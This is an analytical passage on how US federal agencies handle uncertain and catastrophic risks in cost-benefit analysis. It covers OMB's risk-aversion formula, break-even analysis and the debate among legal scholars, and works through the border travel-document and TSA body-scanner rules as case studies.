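An analyst who uses expected values treats a 1% chance of losing $90,000 as equal to a certain loss of $900. Most people would rather take the certain loss, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than the average payout per policy. Economists call this preference *risk aversion*. The *certainty equivalent* of a risk is the certain amount that a person would consider just as good or bad as the risk.

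OMB gave agencies a formula for certainty equivalents in 2023. Suppose a person's income has a probability *p* of falling to a fraction *α* of its normal level. The certain income that the person would consider just as good, as a fraction of normal, is:

[*p* × *α*^(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)]^(1 / (1 − *ε*))

Here *ε* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer, and OMB's default was 1.4. The next table applies the formula to three risks with the same expected loss for someone who earns $100,000.

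| Share of income lost | Probability | Expected loss | Certain loss that would be equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | $900 | $962 |
| 90% | 1% | $900 | $3,682 |
| 99% | 0.91% | $900 | about $11,100 |

Risk aversion hardly matters for the small loss, but for the largest one it multiplies the cost of the risk by about 12. The result also depends heavily on *ε*. In the second row, the equivalent loss is $2,276 if *ε* is 1 and $8,257 if it is 2. OMB acknowledged that estimates of risk aversion vary.

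The formula gives implausible results for a total loss. At OMB's default, as the share of income lost approaches 100%, the equivalent certain loss approaches the person's whole income, however small the probability of the loss. This implies that people would give up everything to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin, which they don't do in practice. An agency could use the formula for an AI accident that caused a deep recession, but not for human extinction.

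OMB allowed agencies to ignore risk aversion in some cases, such as when the effect on each person is modest or people are already fully insured. It also noted that a benefit is worth more if it arrives when people are otherwise badly off. This would generally favor preventing a catastrophe over speeding up progress in a world that is already doing well, though some advances, such as a new vaccine, might be most valuable during a disaster.

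Two of the peer reviewers had reservations about the draft's treatment of uncertainty. Cordes thought it sometimes confused uncertainty in an agency's estimates with the way people and businesses respond to risk. Viscusi objected to its references to alternatives to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. He thought agencies should ignore risk aversion when losses are spread across the population, but accepted it as a legitimate concern when individuals lose a great deal. An AI catastrophe could cause severe losses for nearly everyone, so the usual reason for ignoring risk aversion, that each person's share of the loss is small, would not apply.

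OMB's formula and default value lapsed when the 2003 text was reinstated. Under that text, agencies should generally assume that society is indifferent to risk, and give reasons for any other assumption. An agency can still use certainty equivalents for a rare disaster, but it has to defend the method and the numbers itself.

### When nobody knows the probability

Critics object that any probability for an unprecedented event is invented. An expert who gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe has not measured anything, and the agency's calculation may only make a guess look precise. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion at a probability of 0.1% and $100 billion at 10%.

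Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), an environmental law blog post, calls this a major blind spot in cost-benefit analysis and describes OMB's guidance since 2003 as vague. The criticism is fair, because OMB lets agencies use scenarios when they cannot estimate probabilities but did not explain how to choose between two policies if each is better in a different scenario. OMB also did not explain in 2003 how this permission fits with the requirement for formal analysis of $1 billion rules.

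The usual argument for including uncertain effects is that leaving one out amounts to assuming it is zero. OMB took this view in 2023, when it told agencies not to exclude an effect "simply because its estimation is highly uncertain", arguing that an estimate based on the available evidence is often more accurate than zero. It also told them to be particularly careful when interpreting highly speculative effects. The 2003 circular has no equivalent statement against exclusion.

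In its 2024 emission standards for vehicles, the EPA estimated the value of avoiding climate damage but did not use that estimate to decide how strict the standards should be, because it considered the estimate too uncertain. Graham and Noe argue that without such estimates, regulators have to judge by intuition whether an investment in reducing emissions is worthwhile. That intuition still depends on some view of how likely and how bad the damage is, but nobody outside the agency can examine that view.

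An agency has to justify assuming a probability of zero, as it would any other number, but some guesses are less accurate than zero. If the true chance of a $1 trillion loss is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million. An agency that assumed zero would underestimate the expected loss by $1 million, while one that assumed 1% would overestimate it by almost $10 billion. A guess about the chance of a speculative cure can be wrong in the same way, so an agency needs some evidence about likelihood before it assigns a probability to either the loss or the cure.

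## How break-even analysis works and where it fails

When an agency lacks the evidence to put a number on an effect, it can still calculate how large the effect would have to be to change the decision. It then has to judge only whether the real effect is likely to be larger or smaller than that. This is break-even analysis, which OMB also calls threshold analysis. Agencies have many chances to use it. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, OMB told Congress in 2025 that agencies had not quantified either costs or benefits for 11 of the 30 major rules it reviewed in fiscal year 2023. (The count leaves out rules that mainly redistribute federal money.)

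In its 2003 circular, OMB writes that agencies "should carry out" a threshold analysis when unpriced effects are likely to be important, though elsewhere in the circular it tells them only to consider one. In 2023 OMB wrote that the analysis "may be considered". The 2003 wording is back in force, so an agency that relies on an important unpriced effect, such as a prevented disaster or a delayed medicine, should calculate the threshold. It does not have to follow the result. Farber (2014) notes in *Breaking Bad?* that OMB strongly recommends the calculation but treats it as only one aid to assessing a policy.

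### From one threshold to a curve

Let *C* be a rule's known costs, *B* its known benefits and *X* a benefit that nobody has priced. The rule's net benefits are *B* + *X* − *C*, which equals zero when:

*X* = *C* − *B*

Suppose a rule has quantified benefits *B* and quantified costs *C*. If it also has an unpriced benefit *X*, the rule is worth adopting if the true value of *X* is more than *C* − *B*. If it instead has an unpriced cost *Y*, the rule is worth adopting if the true cost is less than *B* − *C*. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) gives the example of a project with $60 million in benefits and $55 million in quantifiable costs. If the project also does damage that analysts cannot price, the damage would have to reach $5 million to cancel the gain.

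A break-even total is often hard to judge, so agencies usually divide it by the number of people or things the rule affects. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, imagines a clean-water rule that costs $200 million and has only ecological benefits. If the rule slightly improves 20 small lakes, the improvement has to be worth $10 million per lake, which is hard to defend. If it greatly improves 200,000 bodies of water, some of them very large, the improvement has to be worth $1,000 per body of water.

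Sunstein also warns that very small units can mislead. A cost or benefit of $3 a day for each American sounds trivial, but it comes to more than $350 billion a year.

Often two things are unknown at once. In OMB's example from 2023, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths worth $190 million, which leaves a gap of $10 million. The pollution also makes 100,000 people miss an average of two days of work or school a year, or 200,000 days in all. The agency does not know what share of those days the rule would save (*e*) or what each day is worth (*v*). The rule breaks even when 200,000 × *e* × *v* = $10 million, so *e* × *v* has to equal $50:

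| Share of missed days that the rule prevents | Value per day at which the rule breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100% | $50 |
| 75% | $67 |
| 50% | $100 |
| 25% | $200 |
| 10% | $500 |

On a graph, these points form a break-even curve, with positive net benefits above it and negative ones below. An agency that knows something about one variable can use the curve to find what the other must be for the rule to break even. For example, if a missed day costs people at least $200, the rule has to prevent only a quarter of those days.

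OMB suggested a similar approach for catastrophes when an agency can estimate the damage but not how much the rule would reduce its probability. If the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and the rule lowers its probability by Δ*p*, the expected benefit is Δ*p* × *L*. The rule breaks even when:

Δ*p* = (*C* − *B*) / *L*

In another of Sunstein's examples, new airport scanners cost $900 million, their benefits have not been given a dollar value, and the agency argues that a single terrorist attack could cost far more. That argument is not enough, because the benefit also depends on how much the scanners reduce the probability of an attack. If the $900 million is a yearly cost and an attack would cost $9 billion, the scanners have to lower the yearly probability of an attack by 10 percentage points to break even, which means preventing one attack every ten years on average. If the probability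 without the scanners were only 5% a year, even perfect scanners would not break even. An agency therefore needs some idea of the baseline probability to interpret the threshold.

A rule that clears the break-even threshold may still not be the best option. Suppose a mild version of a rule costs $100 million and prevents 1,000 injuries, while a strict version costs $300 million and prevents 2,000. Compared with no rule, the mild version breaks even at $100,000 per injury and the strict one at $150,000. But the strict version prevents the additional 1,000 injuries at a cost of $200,000 each, so it is better than the mild one only if an injury costs society more than that. If an injury costs society $170,000, both versions pass, but the mild one has higher net benefits.

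Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, worries that break-even analysis encourages agencies to consider only the proposal or nothing. An agency whose mild proposal easily passes the test may never calculate whether a stricter one would do more good. OMB addressed this in 2023 by expanding the definition of the method so that agencies could also look for the value that would change which alternative is best, as well as the value that would bring net benefits to zero. The 2003 text includes only the test for zero net benefits, though Clinton's order still tells agencies to choose the option with the highest net benefits.

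### Judging whether a benefit clears the threshold

Calculating a threshold does not show whether the true value is above or below it. Suppose a rule on access to workplace bathrooms costs $200 million a year more than its priced benefits, and helps 200,000 employees who use wheelchairs. To break even, the added safety and dignity would have to be worth $1,000 a year to each of them. Sunstein, who uses this example, admits that whether they are worth that much is not self-evident. He says the question would be much easier if the threshold were $10 million or $200.

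His main remedy is to look for bounds. An agency may not know how many injuries a rule will prevent, but it may have good evidence that the number is at least 500. The rule passes if the lowest plausible benefit is above the threshold and fails if the highest is below it, so in either case the agency does not need a precise estimate. If the threshold falls between the bounds, the agency needs to know more about how likely the values between them are.

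Agencies use break-even analysis when they know too little to make a central estimate, and Farber doubts that they can find reliable bounds either. He is most concerned that they will exclude unlikely but very harmful outcomes. For example, suppose a rule has a threshold of $100 million, with a 95% chance of preventing $20 million of harm and a 5% chance of preventing $4 billion. The benefit is very likely to be below the threshold, but the expected benefit is $219 million. An agency that dismissed the 5% chance as implausible would reject a good rule.

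Farber argues that agencies are bad at imagining such outcomes, citing disasters they failed to anticipate, including the use of passenger jets as weapons, the blowout of a deep-water oil well and nuclear meltdowns after a tsunami. He blames optimism, groupthink and a habit of treating small risks as zero. His list includes only disasters that happened, so it can't show whether agencies usually set their upper bounds too low. That would also require counting the disasters that officials feared but that never occurred. Farber accepts that bias can work in the other direction too, because officials who favor regulation may see only the evidence that supports it.

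When an agency cannot find bounds, Sunstein suggests comparing the effect with harms that agencies have already priced. He cites EPA values of $100,000 to $200,000 for a nonfatal heart attack and $430 for an emergency visit for asthma. To close a $10 million gap, a rule that prevented only asthma visits would have to prevent about 23,000. The value of a statistical life, about $9 million when Sunstein wrote, could serve as a ceiling for nonfatal injuries and illnesses. He also thought it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter, or a modest improvement in water quality, as highly as a human life.

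Farber replies that these values measure different things. The $9 million value of a statistical life comes mostly from wage studies, while the value of otters depends on tourism, ecology and people's wish to protect animals. He would not be surprised if a blue whale were worth more than $9 million on that basis. Framing also affects the answer. Most people would probably pay about 25 cents, the price of one cigarette, to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of a lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, keeping all of it out would be worth about $11 million a year at that rate, more than the value of a statistical life.

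Farber's objection is strong against comparing otters with people, but weaker against comparing one illness with another. A nonfatal injury and a death both harm a person's own health, so it is reasonable to assume avoiding the injury is worth less than avoiding the death. Such comparisons can therefore help assess a delayed treatment for a particular disease, but not scientific progress in general.

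If there are no bounds or useful comparisons, Sunstein would have the agency state the conditions under which the rule is worthwhile, which he calls a *conditional justification*. An example would be "the rule is worth its cost if it prevents at least 40 serious accidents a year." He concedes that critics who consider this little better than flipping a coin have a point, but he argues that the agency has at least disclosed its assumption, so others can challenge it and researchers can test it later. Marisam's *Virtue Analysis* (2014) supports the method for a similar reason. An agency that has to discuss the size of an unpriced benefit finds it harder to justify whatever it likes, because critics can hold it responsible for exaggerating.

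In 2023 OMB similarly told agencies not to imply that they know whether net benefits are positive when they cannot be certain. It referred them to Sunstein's article and to one by the economist Clark Nardinelli on the pitfalls of practical benefit-cost analysis.

Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, want agencies to go further and guess. They argue that agencies that leave benefits unquantified may adopt rules that fail a cost-benefit test "without any way of knowing" whether the benefits exceed the costs. Agencies may also regulate too weakly because they have not counted all the benefits of a stricter rule. Masur and Posner would let agencies supply a subjective probability based on their staff's experience, but agencies would have to build in a way to check the guess, revise it when studies come in, and use the same estimates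 as other agencies.

A guess is more useful than a bare threshold because it commits the agency to a view that others can check. For example, the agency might say that a rule has to prevent 40 accidents to break even and that it expects the rule to prevent about 60. Checking works well for accidents that happen every year but badly for rare disasters. Suppose regulators think a disaster has a yearly probability of either 0.1% or 0.2%, and consider the two equally likely. After ten years without a disaster, they should raise the probability they give to the lower figure from 50% to only about 50.25%.

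Farber would rather base values on surveys of the public, since he sees no reason why an official's intuition about the value of a sea otter should count for more than a bus driver's. Sunstein distrusts such surveys because people often offer to pay the same amount whether the environmental problem is small or large. When the evidence is evenly balanced, Farber would use the statute to break the tie. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires a margin of safety in air quality standards, which suggests that Congress wanted doubts resolved in favor of clean air. This approach gives the decision more democratic support, but it works only where Congress has expressed a preference.

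Farber also points out that Sunstein offers no evidence that break-even analysis leads to better decisions. Researchers could test this by having people apply different methods to the same uncertain problem, or by checking whether benefits later reached the thresholds agencies published. Farber doesn't test his own alternatives either, so neither side has shown that its preferred method works better in practice.

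### Unknown benefits and unknown costs

Suppose a rule has an unpriced benefit *X* and also an unpriced cost *Y*. A measure that might prevent a catastrophe and might also delay a cure is of this kind. Net benefits are now zero when:

*X* = *Y* + (*C* − *B*)

This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has no single solution. If the known costs exceed the known benefits by $50 million, any pair of values in which *X* is $50 million more than *Y* is a break-even point. For example, *X* has to be $50 million when *Y* is zero, and $550 million when *Y* is $500 million.

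Advocates on either side can exploit this by leaving out the unknown that hurts their case. Suppose a rule has known costs and known benefits of $100 million each, plus one cost and one benefit that haven't been priced. Supporters who ignore the unpriced cost can say the rule is worthwhile if it prevents any additional harm, while opponents can leave out the unpriced benefit and call the rule a mistake if any innovation is lost. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the rule is worthwhile because it omits one of the unknowns.

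Sunstein concentrates on benefits, explaining that unpriced costs are much less common and that the analysis is the same for both. The analysis is the same when only one side is unknown, but Marisam, then a law professor at Hamline University, saw that break-even analysis fails when both are. He imagines a proposal to build paths for wheelchair users in a place of great natural beauty. The paths would give more people access to the scenery but spoil some of it. The agency would be "comparing two sets of fuzzy numbers", and an administration could easily adjust either set to get the result it wanted.

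Marisam considers two ways to handle this but does not choose between them. The agency could assess both effects, as OMB requires when a rule reduces one risk and increases another. Or it could presume that the effects cancel out and ignore them, which would leave less room for manipulation but omit things the public cares about.

Canceling is less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that *X* and *Y* are equal and makes the decision depend on which effects analysts have priced. If compliance costs were easy to price and safety benefits were not, most safety rules would fail. If agencies priced the lives a rule would save but not the products it would keep off the market, most rules would pass. The presumption would also give a well-documented benefit the same weight as a far-fetched cost.

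Defenders of break-even analysis have a better answer, which is to put bounds on both the unpriced benefit and the unpriced cost. With a gap of $50 million, a rule passes if the unpriced benefit is at least $300 million and the unpriced cost is at most $200 million. It fails if the benefit is at most $100 million and the cost is at least $80 million. An agency could also plot the unpriced benefit against the unpriced cost, as in OMB's pollution example, and mark the region that the evidence supports. If the break-even line runs through the middle of that region, the agency cannot decide by calculation and should say so.

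### Losses large enough to justify almost any cost

In the formula for catastrophes, the threshold (*C* − *B*) / *L* shrinks as the loss *L* grows. If an agency makes *L* large enough, it can justify almost any cost with a tiny reduction in probability. Sunstein's example of a rule to prevent a financial crisis shows how large the effect can be. The rule costs somewhere between $300 million and $5 billion, and experts disagree on whether a crisis would cost $150 billion, $3 trillion or $51 trillion. He considers such ranges realistic. The resulting thresholds, expressed as the required fall in the probability of a crisis, are:

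| Loss from a crisis | If the rule costs $300 million | If the rule costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 30 |
| $3 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 600 |
| $51 trillion | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 10,200 |

The highest threshold is more than 5,000 times the lowest. Sunstein thinks a reduction of 1 in 30 seems too much to expect from a single rule, while nobody could tell whether a rule had achieved a reduction of 1 in 170,000. Opponents can also use the same arithmetic against a rule. If they claim that the rule might forgo trillions of dollars in future benefits, even a tiny probability of that loss is enough to make the rule fail.

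Some economists and lawyers conclude that agencies should not attempt such calculations. One of them is the Harvard law professor John Coates. Replying to him in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein denies that financial regulators usually know too little, but accepts that cost-benefit analysis may be impossible when they cannot assign probabilities. Masur and Posner are more critical of Coates. They write that they do not understand what it could mean to weigh costs and benefits without quantifying them, as he wants regulators to do.

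Sunstein also argues that regulators can be justified in acting before they can prove their case, because the benefits might be very large and people sensibly buy insurance without knowing the exact risk. But insurance is a weak analogy for an unprecedented catastrophe. Insurers set premiums using records of past fires and accidents, so a homeowner who does not know the probability is relying on the insurer's estimate.

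Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, made a more general argument about extreme losses in 2009, with climate change as his main case. Scientists have little data on extreme warming, so they cannot rule out very bad outcomes, and the probability of a loss may fall only slowly as its size grows. Economists call a distribution of this kind *fat-tailed*. The next table compares two invented hazards. A loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely for the first hazard and a hundredth as likely for the second.

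| Loss | Probability, slow decline | Expected loss | Probability, fast decline | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 100 | $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |
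| Total | | $400 million | | about $111 million |

The largest losses hardly matter with the fast decline, but with the slow decline each further row would add another $100 million, and the total would grow without limit. A rule that eliminated the first hazard at a cost of $350 million would pass if the agency counted the $1 trillion loss and fail if it stopped at $100 billion. The agency's choice of where to stop can therefore decide the result, which makes Farber's warning about cutting off unlikely outcomes more serious.

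Weitzman combined a fat tail with a form of risk aversion in which the harm from losing a dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Under those conditions, the expected harm is infinite, and society should give up almost everything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem" but did not recommend acting on it literally. He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis could depend mainly on how analysts treat the most extreme outcomes, and that economists should be less confident in analyses that ignore them.

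William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built one of the best-known models of the costs of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. It implies that people would pay any price to remove the slightest chance of extinction, a flaw it shares with OMB's 2023 formula for risk aversion. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued that if there is some limit to how bad an outcome can be, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, depending on the rest of the distribution. He also noted that society faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income on each.

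The critics are right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions, but limiting the loss brings back the original difficulty, because somebody has to choose the limit. In the table above, the choice between $100 billion and $1 trillion decides whether the $350 million rule passes. A sensitivity analysis with several limits would at least show readers whether the rule passes only under the most extreme one.

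Farber suggests that agencies could take a weighted average of the best and worst cases instead of using probabilities. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and its benefits could be as low as $20 million or as high as $500 million. Its net benefits are between −$80 million and $400 million, and the weighted average is positive unless the agency gives more than 83% of the weight to the low estimate. The weights show how pessimistic or optimistic the agency is. But if the high estimate is raised to $50 billion, the rule passes unless the low estimate gets more than 99.8% of the weight. Farber acknowledges that this might lead interest groups to exaggerate their scenarios, and adds that they probably have an incentive to do so already.

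Requiring evidence offers better protection. Farber describes a 1986 federal regulation on environmental impact statements, the reports that agencies must write before they approve projects such as dams. Agencies had to discuss even unlikely catastrophic effects, but only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and was not "based on pure conjecture". The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1989. The regulation covered what agencies had to discuss, not how much weight to give it, but the same test could apply to both parts of a break-even calculation. An agency might have excellent evidence that a catastrophe would cost trillions of dollars but no evidence that its rule would make the catastrophe less likely.

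Agencies can sometimes avoid relying on *L* by comparing measures that address the same catastrophe. Suppose one measure costs $2 billion and lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, while another costs $500 million and lowers it by 0.1 points. The cheaper measure gives twice as much protection per dollar, whatever the loss would be. The agency needs to consider the size of the loss only when deciding whether to act at all and whether to pay for the stronger measure. The cheaper measure breaks even at a loss of $500 billion. The stronger one costs another $1.5 billion for another 0.1 points, so it is worth the extra money only if the catastrophe would cost more than $1.5 trillion.

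## Break-even analysis in published safety and security rules

The Department of Homeland Security writes rules to prevent terrorist attacks, which are rare, deliberate and sometimes catastrophic. It can usually estimate what a rule will cost but not how many attacks it will prevent, so it has used break-even analysis. Its rules are the closest precedent for AI safeguards against deliberate misuse. Two rules from other departments, on prison rape and rear-view cameras, show how the method works when the harm is common enough to count.

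### Travel documents at the land borders

US citizens could once return by land from Canada or Mexico without a passport. In 2004 Congress told the Department to develop a plan for reliably checking the identity and citizenship of people entering the country. Under the resulting Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, most adults need a passport, a cheaper passport card or another approved document.

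A consulting firm working for Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Department's border agency, hired the research organization RAND to examine the benefits. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, asked how much of the country's total terrorism risk the rule would have to remove. They divided the rule's yearly cost, *C*, by the expected yearly loss from terrorism without the rule, *L*:

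*R* = *C* / *L*

If terrorism costs $3 billion in an average year and the rule costs $300 million, the rule has to remove 10% of the risk.

To estimate *L*, they used a model built for insurers by Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which also sponsored the RAND center that did the study. The model covers 37 types of attack, from truck bombs to a five-kiloton nuclear weapon, on more than 3,000 targets. Twice a year, experts judge how likely the various attacks are, and RMS combines their judgments with physical models of the damage. The standard estimate was an average of 450 deaths, about 8,350 injuries and $1.3 billion in property losses a year.

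CBP's preferred version of the rule would cost about $360 million a year. The next table shows the share of terrorism risk that it would have to remove to break even:

| How the analysts valued deaths and injuries | Low risk | Standard risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| Willingness to pay, $3 million per death | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
| Willingness to pay, $6 million per death | 18% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
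| Quality of life, $6 million per death | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The highest threshold is ten times the lowest. The first row is the least realistic, because it values life only by a person's work and leaves out pain. The assumed level of risk matters as much as the assumed value of a life. LaTourrette and Willis set low and high risk at half and double the standard estimate because the real uncertainty was hard to characterize, so the true range could be wider.

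They also calculated the break-even threshold for a nuclear detonation in a US city. RMS had modeled 740 versions of this attack, with losses between $2 billion and $625 billion and an average of $42 billion. At a slightly higher estimated cost of $425 million a year, the rule would break even if it prevented one detonation with average losses every 100 years, one with the largest losses about every 1,400 years, or one with the smallest losses about every five years.

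The 1,400-year figure makes the rule seem well worth its cost without accounting for how likely a nuclear attack is or whether a document check would stop one. A check would work only if the attackers went through an official crossing and the new documents exposed them. Terrorists who find one route closed may also choose another route or target. An analyst who counts prevented scenarios treats the whole attack as averted, while one who estimates total risk can at least try to subtract the attacks that move elsewhere. For these reasons, LaTourrette and Willis preferred the percentage version for a rule this broad.

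In the final rule (Federal Register, 2008), CBP estimated the cost at $314 million a year. To break even, the rule had to reduce risk by 5.5% to 14% at the standard level of risk, or by 2.8% to 27% across all assumptions. The agency said it lacked the data to quantify the actual reduction, so readers could not compare it with the break-even threshold.

It could have estimated the share of terrorism risk that comes from attackers who would cross a land border with weak documents, which would have put an upper bound on the rule's risk reduction. This would have been more useful to readers than a more precise value for an injury. The RMS model also includes domestic terrorists, whom a border check would rarely affect, and foreign ones who arrive by air. If the share were a fifth, the rule would have to stop half of the land-border attackers to reduce total risk by 10%. If it were a twentieth,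 the rule could not achieve a 10% reduction even by stopping all of them.

The threshold also had errors in both directions. The RMS model leaves out indirect economic losses, damage to government buildings, and casualties among people who are not at work, such as shoppers and hotel guests. Adding these would raise the expected loss and lower the threshold. The cost estimate in RAND's study leaves out any loss of trade with Canada and Mexico, and adding that would raise the threshold.

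CBP knew much more about costs than about security. It ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 trials and found a 90% chance that the losses to land travelers from 2005 to 2018 would be between $1.5 billion and $3.1 billion, but it had no distribution for the reduction in terrorism.

The analysis's best argument for the rule was that it could shorten waits at the border. A separate study suggested that standard documents with radio chips could save time worth as much as $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion between 2009 and 2018. Net benefits could then reach $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion even if the rule prevented no attacks. These estimates were optimistic, but anyone could later check them by timing the waits.

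CBP rejected a stricter version that would have required a passport book from everyone, including children and cruise passengers. That version would have cost $6.7 billion over the period instead of $2.7 billion, and CBP considered it too burdensome for children and most cruise passengers, who it judged posed little danger. If the threshold rises in proportion to the cost, the stricter version would have had to remove roughly 13% to 34% of terrorism risk at the standard level to break even. CBP did not use this argument to explain its choice.

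### Airport body scanners

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing body scanners in 2008. Unlike metal detectors, they can find plastic weapons and explosives under a passenger's clothes. In 2011 a federal appeals court ordered TSA to take public comment on their use, and the agency published its proposal in 2013. Commenters asked for a break-even analysis, and TSA added one to the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016).

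The agency estimated that about 793 scanners would cost $204.6 million a year, but it did not estimate how much they reduced the risk of an attack. For each of five types of aircraft, it calculated the cost of a suicide bomber destroying the plane, counting the deaths (at $9.1 million each), the price of the plane and the emergency response. It then divided each total by the yearly cost of the scanners to find how often they would have to avert such an attack to break even. The result was once every 5.25 years for a Boeing 737-700, the smallest plane, and once every 23.5 years for an Airbus A380, the largest.

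TSA left out indirect losses, such as the effect on the economy if people became afraid to fly. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, had included them in an earlier critique, with losses between $2 billion and $50 billion. They also expected TSA to deploy 1,800 scanners at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. The next table combines the two sets of assumptions:

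| Loss from one attack | Years between averted attacks at TSA's cost | Years between averted attacks at Stewart and Mueller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1.1 billion (737-700, direct losses) | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| $4.8 billion (A380, direct losses) | 23.5 | 4.0 |
| $26 billion (Stewart and Mueller's mean) | 127 | 22 |
| $50 billion (Stewart and Mueller's upper bound) | 244 | 42 |

To break even, the scanners therefore have to avert an attack every 11 months or every 244 years, depending on the inputs. Even the costs, which should have been easier to estimate, were uncertain. TSA's estimate fell from $296 million a year in the proposal to $205 million in the final rule, mostly because TSA recalculated how many hours its officers spent operating the machines.

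Stewart, an engineer, and Mueller, a political scientist, reached a much harsher verdict than TSA. They began with the chance that a bomber would succeed without scanners. They assumed that he had to get past ten layers of security before boarding, each with a 10% chance of catching him. He then had a 50% chance of avoiding interference from passengers and crew, a 75% chance that his bomb would explode and a 75% chance that the explosion would bring down the plane. Multiplying these together gives a 9.8% chance of success. Scanners would reduce it to 1.2%, so they would save the plane in 8.6% of attempts. For their main calculation they used an average of 7.5%:

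$1.2 billion / ($26 billion × 7.5%) = 0.615 attacks a year

Stewart and Mueller concluded that scanners had to stop more than one "otherwise successful" attack every two years, and critics of the rule repeated this figure to TSA. The wording is misleading because the 7.5% already allows for attempts that would have failed anyway, so 0.615 is the number of attempts needed each year to break even. The scanners would have to avert 7.5% of that number of disasters each year, or one every 22 years, as in the table.

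The same conversion makes TSA's thresholds look much harder to meet. If only 7.5% of attempts fail because of the scanners, averting one A380 disaster every 23.5 years requires an attempt about every 21 months. The 737-700 threshold requires two or three attempts a year. TSA's numbers seem low and Stewart and Mueller's seem absurdly high largely because TSA counts disasters averted, while Stewart and Mueller count attempts.

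The 7.5% is a guess. Stewart and Mueller had no data on how often each layer of security catches a bomber, and they treated the layers as independent, although a terrorist clever enough to evade one may be good at evading the rest. If existing security is weaker than they assumed, the scanners reduce risk by more. When they allowed a risk reduction of up to 20%, the required rate fell to between 0.39 and 0.53 attempts a year, so their conclusion did not depend on the exact figure. They also calculated that it would take 1.6 to 3.3 attempts a year to be 90% certain that the scanners were worthwhile. This test is stricter than the one they recommend elsewhere in the paper, where they argue that governments should be risk-neutral and rely mainly on averages.

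To judge any of these thresholds, a reader needs to know how often people try to blow up planes in a way that scanners could stop. TSA listed four plots involving nonmetallic explosives:

- In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to detonate a bomb in his shoe on a flight to the United States.
- In December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate one in his underwear.
- In October 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen hid bombs in two printer cartridges.
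- In May 2012, the same group developed another underwear bomb.

None of the four plots involved a bomber passing through a US checkpoint, and none destroyed a plane. Reid and Abdulmutallab boarded their flights abroad, as Stewart and Mueller point out, so scanners at US airports would not have screened them. The printer cartridges traveled as cargo. Counting all four plots over eleven years gives a base rate of about one every three years, which looks frequent enough to meet the break-even rate for even the smallest plane. The base rate could be as low as zero, depending on which plots count, and TSA did not explain how it would choose.

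TSA answered that the scanners may have deterred attacks. This is plausible, since a terrorist who expects a scanner may not try. TSA argued that the lack of attacks supported its case, but there would also have been no attacks if the scanners had deterred nobody and no one had been planning one. As one commenter noted, terrorists had also carried out no successful attack from a US airport between September 2001 and the arrival of the first scanners. TSA had a classified analysis of how much the scanners reduced risk, but declined to publish even a summary. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, their comments for the libertarian Cato Institute, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) replied that an agency can publish a risk analysis without revealing technical details or information about threats.

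The scanners also had unquantified costs. Many travelers objected to the loss of privacy. TSA discussed their objections but could not put a number on them, and it entered "N/A" for unquantified costs in the summary table that OMB requires. Some commenters predicted more road deaths as people drove to avoid the scanners. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate of at least 500 extra road deaths a year from earlier airport security measures. TSA replied, reasonably, that the research predated the scanners and concerned much larger changes. But even five additional road deaths a year would add $45.5 million to the annual cost, and the scanners would then have to avert the loss of a 737-700 every 4.3 years instead of every 5.25.

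TSA treated speculative effects inconsistently. It left out the cost of future lawsuits partly because any estimate would be "highly speculative", the phrase OMB used in 2003 for side effects that agencies may leave out. Yet TSA called deterrence a reasonable assumption without estimating it. OMB's rule that agencies apply the same standards to benefits and costs would have required TSA to explain why the evidence for deterrence was better.

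By the time TSA published the threshold, most of the scanners had been in airports for years and the agency had spent about two-thirds of the ten-year cost. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, which George Mason University's Mercatus Center wrote as a comment on the proposal, called the analysis an attempt to justify a decision that TSA had already made. TSA also argued that Congress had told it to prioritize detecting nonmetallic weapons, and that waiting for an attack to prove the critics wrong would defy that instruction. By that reasoning, TSA would have kept the scanners whatever the threshold was. The D.C. Circuit later rejected challenges to the rule in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security*.

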